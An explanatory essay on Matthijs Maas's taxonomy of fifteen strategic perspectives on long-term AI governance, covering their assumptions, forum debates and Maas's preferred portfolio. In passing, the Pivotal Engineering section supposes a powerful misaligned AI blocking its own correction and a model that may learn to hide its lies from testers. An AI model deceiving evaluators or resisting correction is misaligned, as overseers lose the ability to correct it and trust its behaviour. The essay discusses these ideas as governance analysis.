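# Matthijs Maas's Taxonomy of Strategic Perspectives on Long-Term AI Governance

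## What problem was the taxonomy meant to solve?

In July 2022 the legal scholar Matthijs Maas published a list of fifteen "strategic perspectives" on the governance of advanced artificial intelligence. Each is a broad view of what is at stake in the technology over the long run, what a good outcome would look like, and what people should do now to bring it about. Fourteen have names, and the fifteenth is a placeholder for any he had missed. The list opened a planned series, *Strategic Perspectives on Long-term AI Governance*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

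Maas, who has a doctorate in law from Copenhagen, worked on the taxonomy at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and at the Legal Priorities Project, a legal research group that hired him in 2022. He is now a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) and an associate fellow of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, according to LawAI's *Dr Matthijs M. Maas*.

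Maas was writing for a few active researchers at a handful of institutions, about five years after the political scientist Allan Dafoe had drawn up a research agenda for the field. By Maas's account, many of them did not know what the others were working on, or which assumptions lay behind a colleague's choice of topic. They also saw their work as a practical project to make the arrival of advanced AI go well, so confusion about what to do was more serious for them than it would be for a purely academic field.

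The taxonomy's working definition of transformative AI (TAI) is AI with extreme and practically irreversible effects on society's long-term course, comparable to the industrial revolution or carrying existential risk (a risk of human extinction or some equally permanent disaster). It defines long-term AI governance as the study and shaping of norms, laws, policies and institutions so that AI has good effects far into the future. Because TAI is defined by its effects and not by the kind of machine that produces them, people with different technical expectations can use the same definition. But as Maas acknowledged a year later in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (2023), a review of the field's vocabulary, observers may be able to call a system transformative only in retrospect, once it has spread through the economy.

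### The missing intermediate goals

Luke Muehlhauser, who led grant-making on AI governance at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, had already set out the complaint behind the taxonomy in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021). "Longtermist" refers to the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today. Open Philanthropy had been making grants in the area since about 2015 but could not find good uses for its money as quickly as it wanted.

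Muehlhauser attributed this to three bottlenecks that make one another worse. Only a few thousand people, by his estimate, shared the longtermist outlook, and fewer still had the skills for AI governance. A funder can work around this shortage by paying other people to pursue a useful goal for reasons of their own. But it must first know which "intermediate goals" are useful, meaning which nearer-term achievements, such as a particular law or treaty, would raise the odds of a good outcome from transformative AI. Open Philanthropy mostly did not know. It could pay for research to find out, but Muehlhauser found it hard to define such projects in a way that let outsiders carry them out, so the shortage of people limited this research too.

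After hundreds of hours of discussion with other veterans of the field, Muehlhauser reported very little consensus on which goals would do more good than harm. The veterans disagreed on whether faster AI progress raises or lowers existential risk. They also disagreed on whether anyone could reliably align a broadly superhuman system built with familiar methods, that is, make it pursue what its developers or users intend. Someone who doesn't know whether faster progress raises or lowers the risk can't tell whether a campaign to slow AI down helps or hurts, however large its budget. Muehlhauser suspected that consensus had shrunk over the previous few years, partly because the field now had more veterans and therefore more opinions.

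This is one funder's impression, not the result of a survey. Still, a grant-maker who wants to spend more and can't find where to spend it has little reason to exaggerate the difficulty. Open Philanthropy did consider a few goals clearly worth pursuing, including some lines of alignment research and wider awareness of how hard it is to be sure that a complex AI system is safe and secure. Beyond those goals, Muehlhauser advised people to build skills and credibility while research and events made the right goals clearer. They could then use these in a later "AI crunch time", the period when people would make the decisions that most affect the outcome.

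Some of the uncertainty eased fairly soon. In its 2022 annual report, published in May 2023, the Legal Priorities Project noted growing agreement among researchers on measures that looked robustly useful, such as safety evaluations of AI models and governance of the computing power that goes into them. Maas wrote his posts before most of this agreement emerged.

### Clarity, consensus and coherence

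Muehlhauser wrote in a footnote that Open Philanthropy needed a good enough grasp of the problem before it put large sums behind a goal, but did not need experts to agree. He thought understanding and agreement probably go together, and he read the disagreement in this field as a symptom of questions that evidence could not easily settle. Maas made the same distinction between clarity and consensus, and added a third term.

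*Strategic clarity* means having a grounded plan. Maas asked for a model of the technology and the policy world that is detailed enough to show how their parts affect one another, and a roadmap for near-term action based on that model. *Strategic consensus* means that nearly everyone in the field shares the same plan. *Strategic coherence* is more modest and requires only that different groups' actions not undermine one another, or at least not catastrophically.

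Suppose one group has worked out a plan for an international treaty and another has one for better safety practice inside AI companies. Both groups have clarity, but the field has no consensus. The field still has coherence, unless the treaty campaign alarms the companies so much that they stop talking to the second group.

Maas doubted that clarity would be enough to bring about consensus, and if the field can have clarity without consensus, it has to ask whether it needs consensus at all. A single shared plan would prevent quarrels and keep groups from working at cross-purposes. But Maas suggested that a portfolio approach could be acceptable or even preferable. The field would then pursue actions from several perspectives at once, because nobody is certain whose assumptions are true. Each perspective would have its own clear plan, and the groups would take care not to undermine one another's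 work. He left the choice open, but was firm that either way the field needs at least one account of the world that makes clear what to do, given that account's background assumptions.

The last condition matters a great deal. A plan for AI that arrives within five years may specify exactly what to do and still be useless if the technology takes thirty. Clarity in this sense does not guarantee that a plan is right, which seems the best reason to keep several plans alive. The argument about coherence is less developed. Maas gave no test for when interference between groups becomes catastrophic, and groups that do not know each other's plans cannot judge. Someone has to compare the plans first, which requires a common format.

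### What a perspective contains

The format is Maas's definition of a strategic perspective, a cluster of correlated views with four parts:

1. broadly shared assumptions about the main technical and governance features of the problem;
2. a loose theory of victory, meaning an account of what solving the problem would look like and how the world gets there;
3. a set of historical analogies, for comparison, inspiration or guidance;
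4. intermediate strategic goals, with near-term actions that contribute to reaching them.

A theory of victory is thus one of four components and does not determine the other three, so comparing only people's theories of victory can miss differences in what they do. Two people may share the goal of a treaty that keeps dangerous systems from being built, but expect those systems at different times. The one who expects them within a few years will lobby governments now, while the one who expects them in the second half of the century will train diplomats.

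The analogies can shape what a person is prepared to believe about the rest. Maas, for example, recalled in CSER's interview *Matthijs Maas, Research Associate* that he read Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety*, a study of near-accidents in Cold War nuclear forces, as a master's student around 2013. It persuaded him that even highly skilled operators may not be able to keep accidents rare enough when a single disaster would be too many. Anyone who approaches AI from that history will be wary of a plan that requires a laboratory never to make a mistake. Someone whose favourite precedent is a technology that engineers gradually made safe will probably be more patient with such a plan.

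Maas kept the definition. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* repeats the four parts almost unchanged, under the name "strategic approach".

### Parameters, levers and three orders of work

The assumptions in a perspective concern what Maas called strategic parameters. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* defines them as facts about the world that largely fix what kind of strategic problem advanced AI poses for anyone who wants to govern it. They decide which interventions are appropriate, necessary, viable or beneficial, and people who see them differently will usually want different things done. The report distinguishes three kinds:

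- *Technical parameters* describe the technology and its dangers. One example is the timeline, the number of years until advanced AI arrives.
- *Deployment parameters* describe who is developing advanced AI. It makes a difference to almost any plan whether the developers are two or three companies in one country or a large number of firms and states.
- *Governance parameters* describe how well the available instruments work. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" and set the initial threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers improved so fast that officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade, and the controls worked less and less well all the same. A person who expects AI rules to age like that will plan differently from one who expects them to last.

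In 2022 Maas used only two groups, technical and governance, and put the distribution of AI programmes and their inputs under the technical one. The 2023 reports added a separate heading for deployment.

A lever is a tool that an actor, such as a government or an AI company, can use to shape how AI is developed or used. For example, a government's export controls on the chips used to train large models may change which countries can train them. That would alter a deployment parameter, so a strategist cannot treat every parameter as fixed. Levers belong to what Maas called key actors, whose decisions strongly affect the outcome. Everyone else has to work through "pathways", which are ways of persuading or obliging a key actor to use a lever well. A university researcher who advises a ministry is using a pathway, and much of Maas's audience was in roughly that position.

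With these terms Maas sorted the field's existing work into three orders.

| Order | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| First | Understand the strategic parameters of the problem | Timelines; models of how a catastrophe could happen; policymakers' perceptions of AI |
| Second | Map the possible solutions | Where talent and funding sit; which firms or governments matter most; which levers they hold |
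| Third | Choose among solutions, given a view of the problem | Stating one theory of victory; comparing several perspectives |

Maas placed his own project in the third order, under the comparison of perspectives. He wrote that earlier work had been "rich and nuanced" but had not won a large part of the community over to one plan, and that the positions people had informally put forward did not cover all the possible ones. Better forecasts of timelines and better inventories of levers help a person build a plan, but they don't show whether it supports a colleague's plan or gets in its way. There was also less third-order work to draw on. In *Advanced AI governance* (2023), a survey of the literature, Maas found more organised writing on the nature of the problem than on concrete proposals.

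A taxonomy could only partly address Muehlhauser's complaint. If the veterans disagreed because the empirical questions were hard, setting out their disagreement would show where they differ but not who is right. It could still save them from arguing over a treaty when they actually disagree about timelines. Maas's stated aims were similarly limited. He wanted to disentangle the approaches, expose their assumptions and better inform discussion of near-term action. He described the result as tentative theory-building, drawn from years of research and more than two years of focused conversations.

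### What Maas promised and what appeared

In the introductory post, *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* (2022), Maas said he would examine each perspective's assumptions, theory of victory, internal tensions, historical analogies and counter-examples, recommended actions, and strengths and drawbacks. He would then discuss how the perspectives were distributed in the existing community, and four unnamed approaches to navigating between them. Four appendices would cover definitions, earlier work in the field, the project's scope and risks, and a taxonomy of strategic parameters.

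Maas published two posts on 2 July 2022. The introduction presented the perspectives in a table of slogans, which he called oversimplified, and the other post set out the argument about clarity and the three orders of work. When a reader later asked whether the series would continue, Maas said it would, probably as a long report that was still in draft, and offered to share a very rough version privately.

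In May 2023, the Legal Priorities Project titled that report *Handbook on approaches to transformative AI governance*. It would profile fifteen approaches, giving each one's theory of victory, intermediate goals, strengths and drawbacks, along with examples of existing work and historical cases for and against it. According to the Project, several research groups, including CSER, had already commented extensively on parts of the draft. Two background reports would accompany the handbook, one on definitions and one reviewing the literature.

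Both background reports came out that November. Maas announced them in *Three new reports reviewing research and concepts in advanced AI governance* (2023), along with a third on metaphors for AI. The three total 283 pages and supply much of what he had planned for the appendices. The handbook was not among them, and it is not in the selected publications on LawAI's page for Maas, which run to May 2026. His list of forum posts includes no third instalment of the series. A full version may be public elsewhere, but these two sources give the fifteen perspectives only as the slogans of July 2022.

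## What are the fifteen perspectives, and what does each assume?

Every slogan in *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* gives a recommendation, and some also state the belief behind it. For the others, readers must infer the belief from the recommendation. In the table below, an asterisk marks what Maas states, either in these slogans or, for Containing, in an August 2022 essay. Everything else in the last two columns is inference. The groups after the table are also not Maas's, but they follow his order.

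Several slogans mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that matches people across nearly the whole range of intellectual work.

| Perspective | Claim | Assumption about the risk | Point of leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Do research before acting | People know too little to act safely* | Researchers and their funders |
| Pivotal Engineering | Align the first AGI, then act against unsafe systems | There is one chance to get it right* | The team that builds the first AGI |
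| Prosaic Engineering | Improve alignment tools on existing systems and spread them | Dangers appear early enough to fix | AI companies* |
| Partisan | Help a chosen developer to win | There is a race*, and the winner's conduct decides the outcome | One company or government |
| Coalitional | Build TAI in a joint programme | Races are a danger to avert* | Would-be competitors |
| Anticipatory | Make policy now for future TAI | Lawmakers can foresee the danger | Legislators and regulators |
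| Path-setting | Make rules for today's AI that set good precedents | Later rules will grow out of present ones | Legislators and regulators |
| Adaptation-enabling | Keep new AI institutions flexible | Poor arrangements can become locked in* | Designers of laws and agencies |
| Network-building | Build a community of future advisers | The key decisions come at a later "crunch time"* | Whoever then decides* |
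| Environment-shaping | Improve institutions, norms and tools | Better conditions lead to better decisions* | Institutions of many kinds |
| Containing | Delay TAI or never build it | Safe alignment is extremely unlikely* | Governments, AI companies, chip makers |
| System-changing | Change the world fundamentally first | No good outcome is possible otherwise* | Political and economic systems |
| Skeptical | Wait and see | TAI is impossible, its long-term effects lack ethical priority, or nobody can steer them* | None |
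| Prioritarian | Work on other existential risks | Those are more certain, pressing or actionable* | Funders and people choosing careers |
| Perspective X | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |

### Learning first

An Exploratory strategist thinks people still know too little to act usefully or even safely, and so puts research ahead of policy. This strategist tries to influence decisions within the field about which questions researchers take up and which ones funders pay for.

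This advice also depends on an assumption Maas leaves unstated, that research will reduce the uncertainty before TAI arrives. Maas's *Components of strategic clarity* (2022) lists whether AI breakthroughs will come with advance warning as an open technical question. If they don't, researchers may still be refining the answer when it is too late to use it.

### One exam, or continuous practice

Pivotal Engineering and Prosaic Engineering both sound like "do alignment research". They differ over whether developers will be able to learn from their failures.

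In Pivotal Engineering, Maas compares aligning the first AGI to a final exam that developers can take only once, presumably because a badly aligned system that powerful could prevent them from correcting it. Developers would be relying on methods tested only on weaker models, and failure would be permanent. Even if they succeeded, somebody else might build an unsafe AGI a few months later, so the plan includes a pivotal act, a single decisive action that uses the first aligned powerful AI to remove the danger from unsafe systems built by others.

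So besides a solution to alignment, the plan needs the first aligned AGI to be far enough ahead to carry out a pivotal act, and the people in charge of it to be willing to go through with it. *Advanced AI governance* mentions the brief period when only the United States had nuclear weapons as a case in which a country did not use an apparently decisive advantage. Similar restraint by the people in charge of the AGI would reassure anyone who fears pivotal acts, but it would also cause the plan to fail.

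The name Prosaic Engineering presumably comes from "prosaic AGI". *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* uses this term for AGI that requires no fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works, and places it among the approaches that give existing methods more computing power and data. If advanced AI arrives that way, researchers can prepare by refining their tools on existing systems. They also share these tools widely and press AI companies to manage risks better, for example by testing models for dangerous abilities or giving the board authority to pause research. Judging by its slogan, the perspective assumes that dangerous behaviour will show up first in milder forms, that a remedy for one model will carry over to the next, and that most developers will adopt it.

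Suppose a laboratory catches its model lying to testers and trains it not to lie. A Prosaic engineer would count this as progress, publish the method and look for the next fault. A Pivotal engineer would ask whether the model had stopped lying or had learned which lies the testers catch, and whether anyone could tell the difference in a system far more capable than humans. Maas noted in 2023 that the leading laboratories had put much of their effort into scaling up existing methods. That supports the prosaic forecast of how AGI will be developed, but a Pivotal engineer can accept the forecast and still think the last step will differ from earlier ones.

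### A champion or a joint programme

Partisan and Coalitional strategists accept that somebody will build TAI, and they try to influence who does. A Partisan picks one competitor and helps it build TAI first. In his slogan for this perspective, Maas gives two reasons, joined by "and/or": the champion will develop the technology safely, or it will use it in the service of good values. One can hold without the other, since a careful laboratory may answer to a repressive government, and a democracy may develop TAI too hastily to be safe.

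A Partisan takes the race as given and backs one contender. This implies that the winner will gain lasting influence, that outsiders can tell in advance who would use it well, and that the chosen contender will not change under pressure. A Coalitional strategist wants to prevent the race. Developers who work together have no need to skip safety tests for fear of coming second, and they can share the benefits. But they must trust one another not to run secret programmes, and their joint programme has to stay ahead of anyone outside it.

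The boundary is less clear in practice. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), a LawAI essay, discusses one plainly Partisan proposal. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expects the US government to bar private companies from working on transformative AI and to put trillions of dollars into an "AGI Manhattan Project", perhaps from 2027 or 2028. The essay also mentions the "entente strategy" of Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, in which a coalition of democracies would control the AI supply chain and distribute the benefits. This strategy seems closer to Partisan, with the coalition as the champion, because the coalition leaves out its main rivals and still races against them.

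*Advanced AI governance* lists historical precedents for both approaches. It cites the Manhattan Project both as a national crash programme and as a race that may have begun from a mistaken belief about what a rival was doing. Anyone who argues for backing a champion by pointing to a competitor risks making the same mistake. The joint projects include the particle physics laboratory CERN, the International Space Station and the Human Genome Project. None of them would have given a member a decisive military advantage, so they are weak evidence that rivals would share AGI. A closer case is John F. Kennedy's 1963 offer to turn the Apollo programme into a joint moon expedition with the Soviet Union. According to Maas, Nikita Khrushchev was eager to accept, but Kennedy was killed, the Soviets distrusted similar offers from the next administration, and Khrushchev lost power in 1964.

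### One rule, written three ways

Maas's slogans for Anticipatory, Path-setting and Adaptation-enabling all begin with "regulate", and all three approaches work through legislators and regulators. But each kind of strategist would write the same rule differently, such as a requirement that outside experts test an AI system for dangerous abilities before its developer deploys it.

- *Anticipatory:* "No developer may operate a system that can design and train its own successor without human direction until a licensing authority has tested it and approved the safeguards." Legislators pass this today, although it may apply to nothing for years.
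- *Path-setting:* "Any company that sells an AI system for medical advice must first have outside experts test it, and must publish the results." This rule deals with a present-day product. Its supporters hope that by the time TAI arrives, everyone will take outside testing for granted.
- *Adaptation-enabling:* "Developers of frontier models must have outside experts test them before release. The regulator decides which models count and which tests apply, and reviews both every year." The power to revise the rule is as important as the rule.

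The Anticipatory version works only if legislators can describe the danger before they have seen it. *Advanced AI governance* counts the 1967 Outer Space Treaty among the successes of early action, but it also cites weather modification and deep seabed mining, which attracted legal attention long before the technologies were ready. Maas calls the typical failure "governance misspecification", in which the legal category no longer matches the danger it stands for. For example, a developer could escape the rule above by having an employee approve each step the system takes. Maas also names Anticipatory, Pivotal Engineering and Containing as perspectives that may call for far-reaching and hard-to-reverse action on limited information.

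A Path-setting strategist needs to predict less but must believe that later rules will grow out of early ones. Maas's example of path dependency, the diverging rules on genetically modified crops in the United States and Europe, suggests that they do. Path dependency also makes bad precedents last. The medical rule could be one, because it ties testing to the sale of a product, and a powerful system may be dangerous inside the laboratory before anyone sells it.

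The Adaptation-enabling version relies less on legislators' foresight and more on regulators' ability to notice change and respond well. Even a revisable rule needs a definition to start from, and *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* compares several for "frontier model". A computing-power threshold may not track what a model can do. If regulators define the frontier relative to the best existing models, the definition moves with the technology, but an older model can drop out of it while still dangerous. A list of dangerous abilities is more stable, but it works only if testers can detect them.

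### Radical optionality

*Radical Optionality* makes a detailed case for something close to Adaptation-enabling. Winter and Bullock start from four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.
2. Its abilities, benefits and risks, and the best response to them, are profoundly uncertain.
3. A technology this important to national security will inevitably require some government oversight.
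4. Governments will need years to build the capacity for it.

They conclude that governments should avoid overregulating in the short term while building the ability to regulate well. The "radical" part is that, given the stakes, they would have governments spend almost without limit on this preparation, even on a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing.

Winter and Bullock object to anticipatory governance on the grounds that governments have been terrible at predicting technology. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 dealt with home taping, but the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost immediately. The hands-off American approach to the early internet looks better in hindsight. These two cases are hand-picked, and the Outer Space Treaty is a counterexample. Winter and Bullock also argue that regulatory regimes are hard to change once in place.

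Their discussion of definitions fits Maas's label most closely. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model, and had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model it was built on. That figure leaves out other development costs, but the gap is still very large. Changing the threshold would have taken a new bill, whereas an agency could have updated its own definition much faster. Earlier drafts had a definition that was easier to update. Legislators probably added the cost threshold to reassure start-ups that the law would not reach them, since companies can rely less on a rule that officials can easily change.

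Other parts of the essay fit Adaptation-enabling less well. Many of its proposals concern what governments know and whom they employ, such as reporting duties for AI companies, whistleblower protection, model evaluations, and faster hiring of experts. In Maas's terms these are mostly Environment-shaping, and gathering information also has an Exploratory purpose. Winter and Bullock also want to postpone heavy restrictions, which Adaptation-enabling does not require. A strict licensing law with an annual review would satisfy Maas's slogan, but they oppose strict licensing at this stage.

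Winter and Bullock prefer to wait because of what they call a rough heuristic, that new technologies have typically benefited society in the long term. Someone who considers AI an exception could want both flexible institutions and strict rules. Bullock (2026) accepts that anyone confident in the safety benefits of restrictive rules will find that the strategy does not go far enough, though he thinks they should still prefer it to the status quo. It is also unclear when the waiting should end, because Winter and Bullock suggest rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs but do not say what the event should be.

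### Preparing people and institutions

A Network-builder expects a "crunch time", much as Muehlhauser did, and wants talented, well-connected people in place beforehand to advise the key decision-makers, whoever they turn out to be. The unstated assumptions are that people will recognise the moment, that the decision-makers will listen, and that the advisers will have something useful to tell them by then. Maas's precedents include the expert communities that helped bring about nuclear arms control agreements.

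Proponents of environment-shaping try to improve institutions, norms, cooperation or tools so that others can make later decisions under better conditions, without having to take part in those decisions themselves. Maas's list also includes the "regulatory target surface", which seems to mean the parts of AI development that laws can regulate. For instance, if training requires huge numbers of specialised chips, officials can regulate the chips.

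A commenter asked Maas where to place a plan to give everyone an accurate picture of the risk and trust them to respond sensibly. He answered that it depends on what the campaigner wants from the audience. The plan is Anticipatory if the campaigner wants support for a particular policy, and Environment-shaping if the campaigner has no definite policy in mind and hopes that informed people will find a good one.

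### Delay, refusal and upheaval

Containing covers two aims, delaying TAI and preventing it altogether. Someone who wants ten more years for alignment research may still want the technology eventually. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal forum Verfassungsblog, Maas set out what people would have to assume to refuse it permanently. Longtermists have generally wanted aligned AI eventually, for its benefits and its help against other catastrophes, but they might give it up for good if they thought the chance of safe alignment was astronomically small.

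Most of the essay is about whether restraint is possible at all, given the military and commercial pressure to compete. Maas's answer is a long list of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built:

- The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" weapons.
- Edward Teller's design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima stayed on the drawing board.
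- Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era.
- A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet.
- In the early 1990s the American military research agency DARPA dropped a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think".

In a forum comment, Maas put the survey behind the essay at about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed much more analysis.

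Maas argued that people underestimate how common restraint is because they forget the weapons that nobody built. They also tend to assume in hindsight that an abandoned technology would never have worked. Some technologies were indeed abandoned because they were expected to fail or cost too much. Others were abandoned because of bureaucratic infighting or diplomatic bargaining, and a few because of treaty commitments, public pressure or real concern about risk. Maas concluded that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than one would expect from rational self-interest.

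The evidence is uneven. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for five thousand years because nobody had thought of it, so it is a poor example of restraint. The essay attributes the decline of early electric cars to the more masculine image of petrol engines, but poor batteries may explain much of it. A list of abandoned technologies also cannot show how often restraint succeeds without counting the dangerous technologies that states went on to build.

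Such a count exists for nuclear weapons. According to the essay, states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 weapons programmes they had undertaken or considered. *Advanced AI governance* breaks down a similar count: ten states acquired the bomb, seven ran a programme and then abandoned it, and there is evidence that 14 to 23 deliberately chose not to try. Most states that held back therefore did so before starting a programme. AI development is well under way, so the seven states that abandoned a programme are the closer comparison.

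Maas saw other obstacles to restraint. In the past, restraint was more likely when a technology had no profitable uses during its development, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. These conditions are weak or absent for AI. In the Effective Altruism Forum version of the essay, *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint* (2022), he wrote that he did not yet consider restraint warranted, only worth exploring. If it became necessary, he thought lawyers could look beyond treaties, for example to measures that redirect investment in computer hardware.

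A System-changing strategist thinks that no outcome will be good unless the world first changes fundamentally. Maas's slogan does not specify the change, which could be political, economic or moral. The implied fear is that present institutions would misuse even a well-aligned AI. A supporter must also believe that the change can come in time. Training regulators is a way of shaping the environment, but a System-changer would doubt that any regulator could do the job under the present order.

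### Doubters and the empty row

Maas gives three very different reasons someone might hold the Skeptical position. They may think TAI is impossible, or that it may come but effects on the far future should not take priority over the needs of people alive now, or they may care about the far future but doubt that anyone can reliably influence it. Maas assigns all three views a wait-and-see approach, but someone with the second view might want strict rules now against harms that AI already causes. The claim that TAI is impossible has become harder to defend since 2022. Winter and Bullock report that engineers at some leading laboratories say current AI systems write a significant majority of the code for the next generation.

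A Prioritarian accepts that existential risks matter but would rather work on one other than AI, such as engineered pandemics. (The term is unrelated to prioritarianism in moral philosophy, which gives extra weight to the interests of the worst off.) Prioritarians may compare risks by how likely they are or by how much anyone can do about them. Someone could consider AI the greater threat and still choose pandemics because useful measures against them are better understood. Donors and people choosing a career face this decision.

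Filling the placeholder row, "Perspective X", would take a different idea of what the problem is, or of who could solve it. A mixture of the other fourteen perspectives, such as a joint programme under a licensing law, would not be enough.

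## Are the perspectives rivals, or parts of one plan?

Maas followed the slogans in *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* with a second table, which sorts the perspectives by overall optimism or pessimism about the technical problem and about governance. He called the mapping oversimplified, and he corrected it after a reader noticed that it listed Adaptation-enabling under another name, "capability-scalable".

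The same reader worried that the grid seems to assign one perspective to each combination of optimism about the technology and optimism about governance. The reader thought that a person's strategy reveals a lot about their optimism, but that any level of optimism is compatible with several reasonable strategies, and that identifying the best one would take many more dimensions. The reader suggested a scatterplot like the "political compass", where several strategies can occupy the same area. Maas agreed that this would be much better, admitted that he wasn't good with the editing tools, and said he would add the reader's caveat.

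He was right to concede this, because equally optimistic people may still expect TAI at very different times. For some perspectives, we can't even reliably infer optimism from strategy. Support for Containing is strong evidence of how optimistic someone is, but a Skeptic who thinks TAI is impossible may have no opinion on how hard it would be to align, and a Network-builder could hold almost any position on the grid.

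### Ten perspectives at once

Another reader questioned sorting people by perspective. This reader identified with ten of the perspectives and thought that was the correct position. The reader argued that there are several ways to make the future go better and that people should pursue all of them, adapting as the facts change and as chances to coordinate come up. The reader also rewrote the perspectives as actions. Backing a champion became increasing the leader's lead time and making the leader more benevolent or wise, and the Prioritarian entry became "Do non-AI good stuff".

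The reader's list keeps the actions from Maas's four-part definition of a perspective but leaves out the assumptions. A System-changer thinks no outcome can be good without fundamental change, while the list only includes improving institutions and civilisation in general. The claim that TAI is impossible has no counterpart in the list, because it isn't a way of improving anything. Actions are much easier to combine than assumptions. A donor can fund both alignment research and pandemic preparedness, but nobody can consistently believe both that TAI is impossible and that developers will get one chance to align it.

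A commenter, tamgent, agreed that a community should pursue many strategies but doubted that any individual would weight them all equally. Tamgent suggested assigning each strategy a probability and dividing resources accordingly. The first reader accepted that the strategies differ in value and in how many resources they deserve, but asked what the probabilities would be probabilities of. This was a good question, because a course of action is neither true nor false, and tamgent then spoke of shares of a budget instead. But anyone who sets those shares has to rely on judgements about timelines, alignment and governments, and the rewritten list leaves those assumptions out.

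In his reply, Maas admitted that the term "strategic perspective" wrongly suggests that people must pick one, when he meant only a loosely coherent cluster of views. He thought a portfolio of perspectives was probably better, under present uncertainty, than a consensus on any one. But he agreed with tamgent that the case for a portfolio rests mostly on that uncertainty. Once people take firmer positions on how events will go, some approaches become poor uses of effort, and some call for actions that interfere with one another.

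Maas gave two examples of interference. In the first, an Anticipatory strategist would talk to policymakers explicitly about AGI, while some Path-setters, Network-builders and Pivotal engineers would rather avoid the subject, for different reasons. Maas did not list the reasons, but talk of AGI might make a modest rule about medical software seem far-fetched, use up credibility that advisers want to save for later, or encourage a government to start a race. In the second, a Partisan wants to align the community with one actor, which makes it harder for a Coalitional strategist, or a Path-setter who works through international bodies, to deal with everyone.

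Only the point about investment depends on how sure people are. Groups can split a budget, but a funder who becomes convinced that TAI is decades away will move money from emergency plans to training regulators. Interference can happen while everyone is still uncertain. If one group tells a minister that AGI could end human life, another group can no longer introduce the subject quietly, even if both groups are unsure about timelines.

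The reader was right that most of the actions are compatible and that nobody needs to adopt one perspective as an identity. But Maas was right that "do all of these" fails for certain pairs, and groups need to agree on how to handle those pairs more than they need better forecasts. One commenter suggested setting aside which perspectives are true and thinking from inside each one to generate ideas. That helps with brainstorming, but it doesn't help a funder decide what to pay for.

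### When the same campaign fits several perspectives

Maas classed the plan to tell everyone the truth about misalignment risk as Anticipatory or Environment-shaping, depending on the campaigner's purpose. Two campaigners could therefore give the same talk and belong to different perspectives, and an observer would have to ask them what they hoped the audience would do. A campaigner's purpose can also change, since someone who starts without a policy may well adopt one after a few months of answering questions.

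A proposal now in dispute is harder to fit into Maas's categories. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), which concerns what OpenAI, Anthropic and their employees should do. Scott Alexander has argued against it, and Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin have defended it. Raising awareness is more or less the plan from the forum. Stopping resembles Containing, but Maas's slogan for that perspective begins with "coordinate", and a company that stops alone is not coordinating with anyone. If the company stops mainly to make its warning believable, the whole proposal could count as Environment-shaping.

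Maas's labels therefore describe people's aims better than their actions. This makes organisations hard to classify, because their members often agree on an action while having different aims.

### Maas's own preference

When a reader asked Maas which perspective was his, he said he would rather not anchor people before he had finished the series, but he gave a "weakly held" answer for those who wanted it. By default he would pursue a portfolio of six perspectives: Exploratory, Prosaic Engineering, Path-setting, Adaptation-enabling, Network-building and Environment-shaping. He would switch to Anticipatory and Pivotal Engineering if timelines were extremely short and the chances of alignment reasonably good, and to Containing if alignment was extremely unlikely to succeed.

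The table sets out what this rule implies. The middle row is an inference, since Maas did not mention intermediate odds.

| Chance that alignment succeeds | TAI extremely soon | TAI later |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably good | Anticipatory and Pivotal Engineering | Default portfolio |
| Poor, but not hopeless | Default portfolio, for want of another instruction | Default portfolio |
| Extremely low | Containing | Containing |

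Maas explained the default portfolio by his uncertainty. He leaned towards perspectives that produce information, support many others or keep options open, and he was wary of drastic steps on limited evidence. These reasons cover four of the six perspectives in the portfolio, but he gave no separate reason for including Prosaic Engineering or Path-setting. Although he included Adaptation-enabling, he said in the same comment that he was not convinced there were enough grounds to make either it or Containing a major pillar for direct action. He considered both underexplored and wanted people to study them in more detail. Presumably he meant Adaptation-enabling to have a small share, or one made up mostly of research.

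The weakest cell covers TAI that arrives extremely soon with poor but not hopeless odds of alignment. This combination is plausible, since plenty of people who expect TAI soon also think alignment might go either way. The rule leaves a person in this cell with the default portfolio, much of which takes years to have an effect. A Network-builder needs time to train advisers, and a Path-setter needs time for precedents to take hold. Maas remarked that under very short timelines many of the perspectives fall away or look less actionable.

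Maas's rule also doesn't account for governments, although governance is one of the two dimensions of the optimism table. Containing depends on states or companies agreeing to hold back. If alignment looks hopeless and the main powers will not negotiate, the rule still leads to Containing and has no fallback.

The rule also leaves unclear when to switch, because Maas put no numbers on "extremely short" or "extremely low". A person who gives a 30% chance to TAI within three years has not clearly met the condition, but would be rash to ignore that chance. Waiting for certainty is also risky, since a treaty to contain AI could take years to negotiate. Another reader suggested that each profile in the series list evidence that should change a person's mind, including things they might observe over the coming years or decades. Maas promised to add this, which would have helped people judge when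 to switch.

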